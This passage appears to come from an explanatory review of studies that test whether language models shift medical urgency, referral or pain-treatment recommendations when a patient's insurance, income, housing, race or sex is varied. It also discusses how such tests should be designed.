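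However, Zhang's insurance phrases bundle insurance status with delayed care. One patient has comprehensive private insurance, while the other is uninsured and has delayed care because of the cost. Someone who has put off care may well be sicker, so a more urgent rating could be medically reasonable.

### Why insurance and income have to appear together

Adding one phrase at a time can't show whether insurance still matters once the model knows the family's income and neighbourhood. A model that reads "uninsured" may infer that the family is poor and react to that, which is a failure of information equivalence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, other social details made a bigger difference than insurance did. The table repeats the same subtraction for four pairs of phrases, and a negative number means a net shift towards higher urgency:

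| Phrases compared | First phrase | Second phrase | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Commercial coverage, uninsured** | 17.05 | 9.38 | 7.67 |
| **Speaks English, needs an interpreter** | 9.37 | −8.24 | 17.61 |
| **High-income neighbourhood, low-income area** | 12.79 | −5.40 | 18.19 |
| **Stable housing, unstable housing or homelessness** | 17.61 | −13.06 | 30.67 |

The model might respond to insurance itself, or it might only use insurance to infer income. The published figures fit both explanations. Income alone would produce the whole insurance difference if "commercial coverage" made the model 42 percentage points more likely than "uninsured" to treat a child as coming from a high-income neighbourhood (0.42 × 18.19 = 7.6).

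A much larger test also found that models respond to income and housing. For *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different social descriptions. The results, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, cover more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for patients described as high-income than for those described as low- or middle-income. They also directed homeless patients more often to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. These differences remained after correction for the number of comparisons. Changing only the stated insurance could produce the same differences if models infer income or housing from it.

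To separate the effect of insurance from that of income, a team can write nine versions of each case, combining private insurance, Medicaid or no stated insurance with a high income, a low income or no stated income. For 352 cases, that requires 3,168 ratings from each model, which takes little computing. If the gap in ratings between private insurance and Medicaid is large when income is missing but disappears when income is stated, whether high or low, the model was probably using insurance as a clue to income.

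The Medicaid version also matters because Aljohani and colleagues compared commercial insurance with no insurance, and the telephone audits show that offices can treat uninsured and Medicaid patients very differently.

### Tests that varied insurance together with other traits

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese study, comes closest to the design just described. It varied insurance, income, education, ethnicity and sex independently, with two levels each, to make 32 versions of each of 19 medical cases. Running every version 25 times on each of three Chinese models produced 45,600 responses.

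The models recommended sending insured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points less often than uninsured patients. The corresponding difference was only 0.8 points for high income and 1.1 for belonging to the Han majority. Because the team crossed income with insurance, differences in stated income can't explain the 4.5 points. But a model could still infer something else from a lack of insurance, such as unemployment.

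The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 19 cases. That consistency is more convincing than the very small *p*-values, because 25 answers to one prompt provide less information than answers to 25 different prompts. Most of the difference came from Qwen-turbo, one of the three models. If the other two had shown no difference, Qwen-turbo's would have been about 13.5 points, so the average doesn't describe any of the models well.

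Liu and colleagues compared the two levels of one trait at a time, so the 4.5-point gap is a main effect, averaged over the other traits. The gap could be 9 points among low-income patients and zero among high-income patients.

Liu and colleagues interpret the referrals as a possible refusal to treat uninsured patients, perhaps because these patients are less able to pay. This is closer to a scheduling decision than an urgency rating is. But their interpretation depends on the reasons for the referrals, which could also be attempts to find cheaper care. Lack of insurance is also rare in China. In the national survey data they use, 0.5% of people with high blood pressure are uninsured, so half of the prompts described an unusual patient.

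Insurance affected other answers less. It changed the average rank of the correct main diagnosis on the models' lists in 2 of the 19 cases, while the patient's sex did so in 8. None of the five traits made a significant difference to recommendations for advanced imaging. Insurance can evidently affect a model's recommendation about where a patient should go while hardly affecting its diagnosis.

The other factorial test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), used a consumer product from OpenAI that answers medical questions. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues asked ChatGPT Health how urgently patients should seek care. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether a statement played down the symptoms. They applied the 16 combinations to 60 patient descriptions, which gave 960 responses.

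The barrier had no clear effect. In urgent cases with a single correct answer, the service recommended care that was too slow for 17.0% of patients without a barrier and 14.3% of those with one. The odds ratio was 0.51, but its 95% interval was 0.13 to 1.95, so a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible. In borderline cases, the share of shifted recommendations was 7.1% without the barrier and 9.6% with it, a difference that could also be due to chance. Playing down the symptoms raised that share from 3.3% to 13.3%, so the test could detect an effect of that size.

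Even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of insurance, because the barriers included a lack of insurance or transport, according to MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test*. The prompts also identified Black patients as Black but gave no race for White patients, so the comparison of races had no explicit baseline.

### Stating a trait and implying it

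A booking agent may learn about insurance indirectly, such as from a ZIP code, and a model could respond differently to a hint than to a plain statement. Developers train models to be careful about traits such as race, so a model might answer more guardedly when the word "Black" appears in a prompt than when a name suggests it.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested this idea for race but not for insurance. They asked 17 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to rate patients' pain and decide whether to give opioids. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others suggested race only through a name. Some models ran with more than one setting, so the study tested 24 configurations and collected 58,080 responses.

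None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Young and Matthews compared Black and White patients in 17 configurations on the larger of two sets of cases. When the prompt stated the patient's race, Black patients got slightly higher pain ratings in 15 configurations, with a median difference of 0.03 points on a ten-point scale. With names alone, they got higher ratings in 12, with a median difference of 0.02. There was thus little sign of a bias against Black patients that appeared with names but not with stated race. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

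Young and Matthews also mention a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues that did include insurance. In that audit, a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not.

Three details of the pain study would carry over to a test of insurance:

- **Using several versions of each cue.** One model, gemma3 12B, rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher on average than that of a White man called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than that of a White man called Todd Walsh. With Baker as the only reference, the model would have seemed to favour every other group. A single insurance plan could mislead a tester in the same way.
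- **Measuring random variation.** When Young and Matthews repeated an identical prompt with a new random seed, another model changed its pain rating in 35% of pairs. Across the configurations in the second part of the study, changing the patient's identity as well as the seed changed the answer only slightly more often than changing the seed alone (a median of half a percentage point).
- **Leaving the model something to decide.** In a pilot, the case notes included the patient's own pain score, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their responses. A referral letter that says "see within two weeks" could similarly hide an effect of insurance on the date.

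### From urgency ratings to appointments

A gap in urgency ratings doesn't show even the direction of a gap in appointments. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B tended to rate uninsured children as more urgent than commercially insured ones, so a clinic that used those ratings to set dates would see uninsured children sooner. In the audit that Helen Levy described, however, human schedulers gave uninsured callers with only $20 far fewer appointments than privately insured callers. A lack of insurance may raise a model's urgency rating because it suggests poor health, but make a clinic less willing to book the patient because it suggests that the bill will go unpaid.

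The models in these tests also lacked most of what a deployed scheduler uses, including a calendar, an insurance check and clinic rules about which payers to accept. ChatGPT Health was a real product, but it gave advice and did not book visits.

Several of the models were old or small. Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-4o-mini both date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently, though not necessarily better. Aljohani and colleagues found that neither larger size nor medical training reliably made ratings more stable. Fine-tuning their own model on triage cases did help, reducing the share of ratings changed by "commercial coverage" from 19.9% to 8.5%.

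Even the same model can give different answers depending on how it is run. Young and Matthews ran a compressed copy of Gemma 3 12B on their own computer and a copy with higher numerical precision through a commercial service. The pain ratings barely changed, but the commercial copy recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often. The two setups also differed in software and prompt format, so the cause is unclear.
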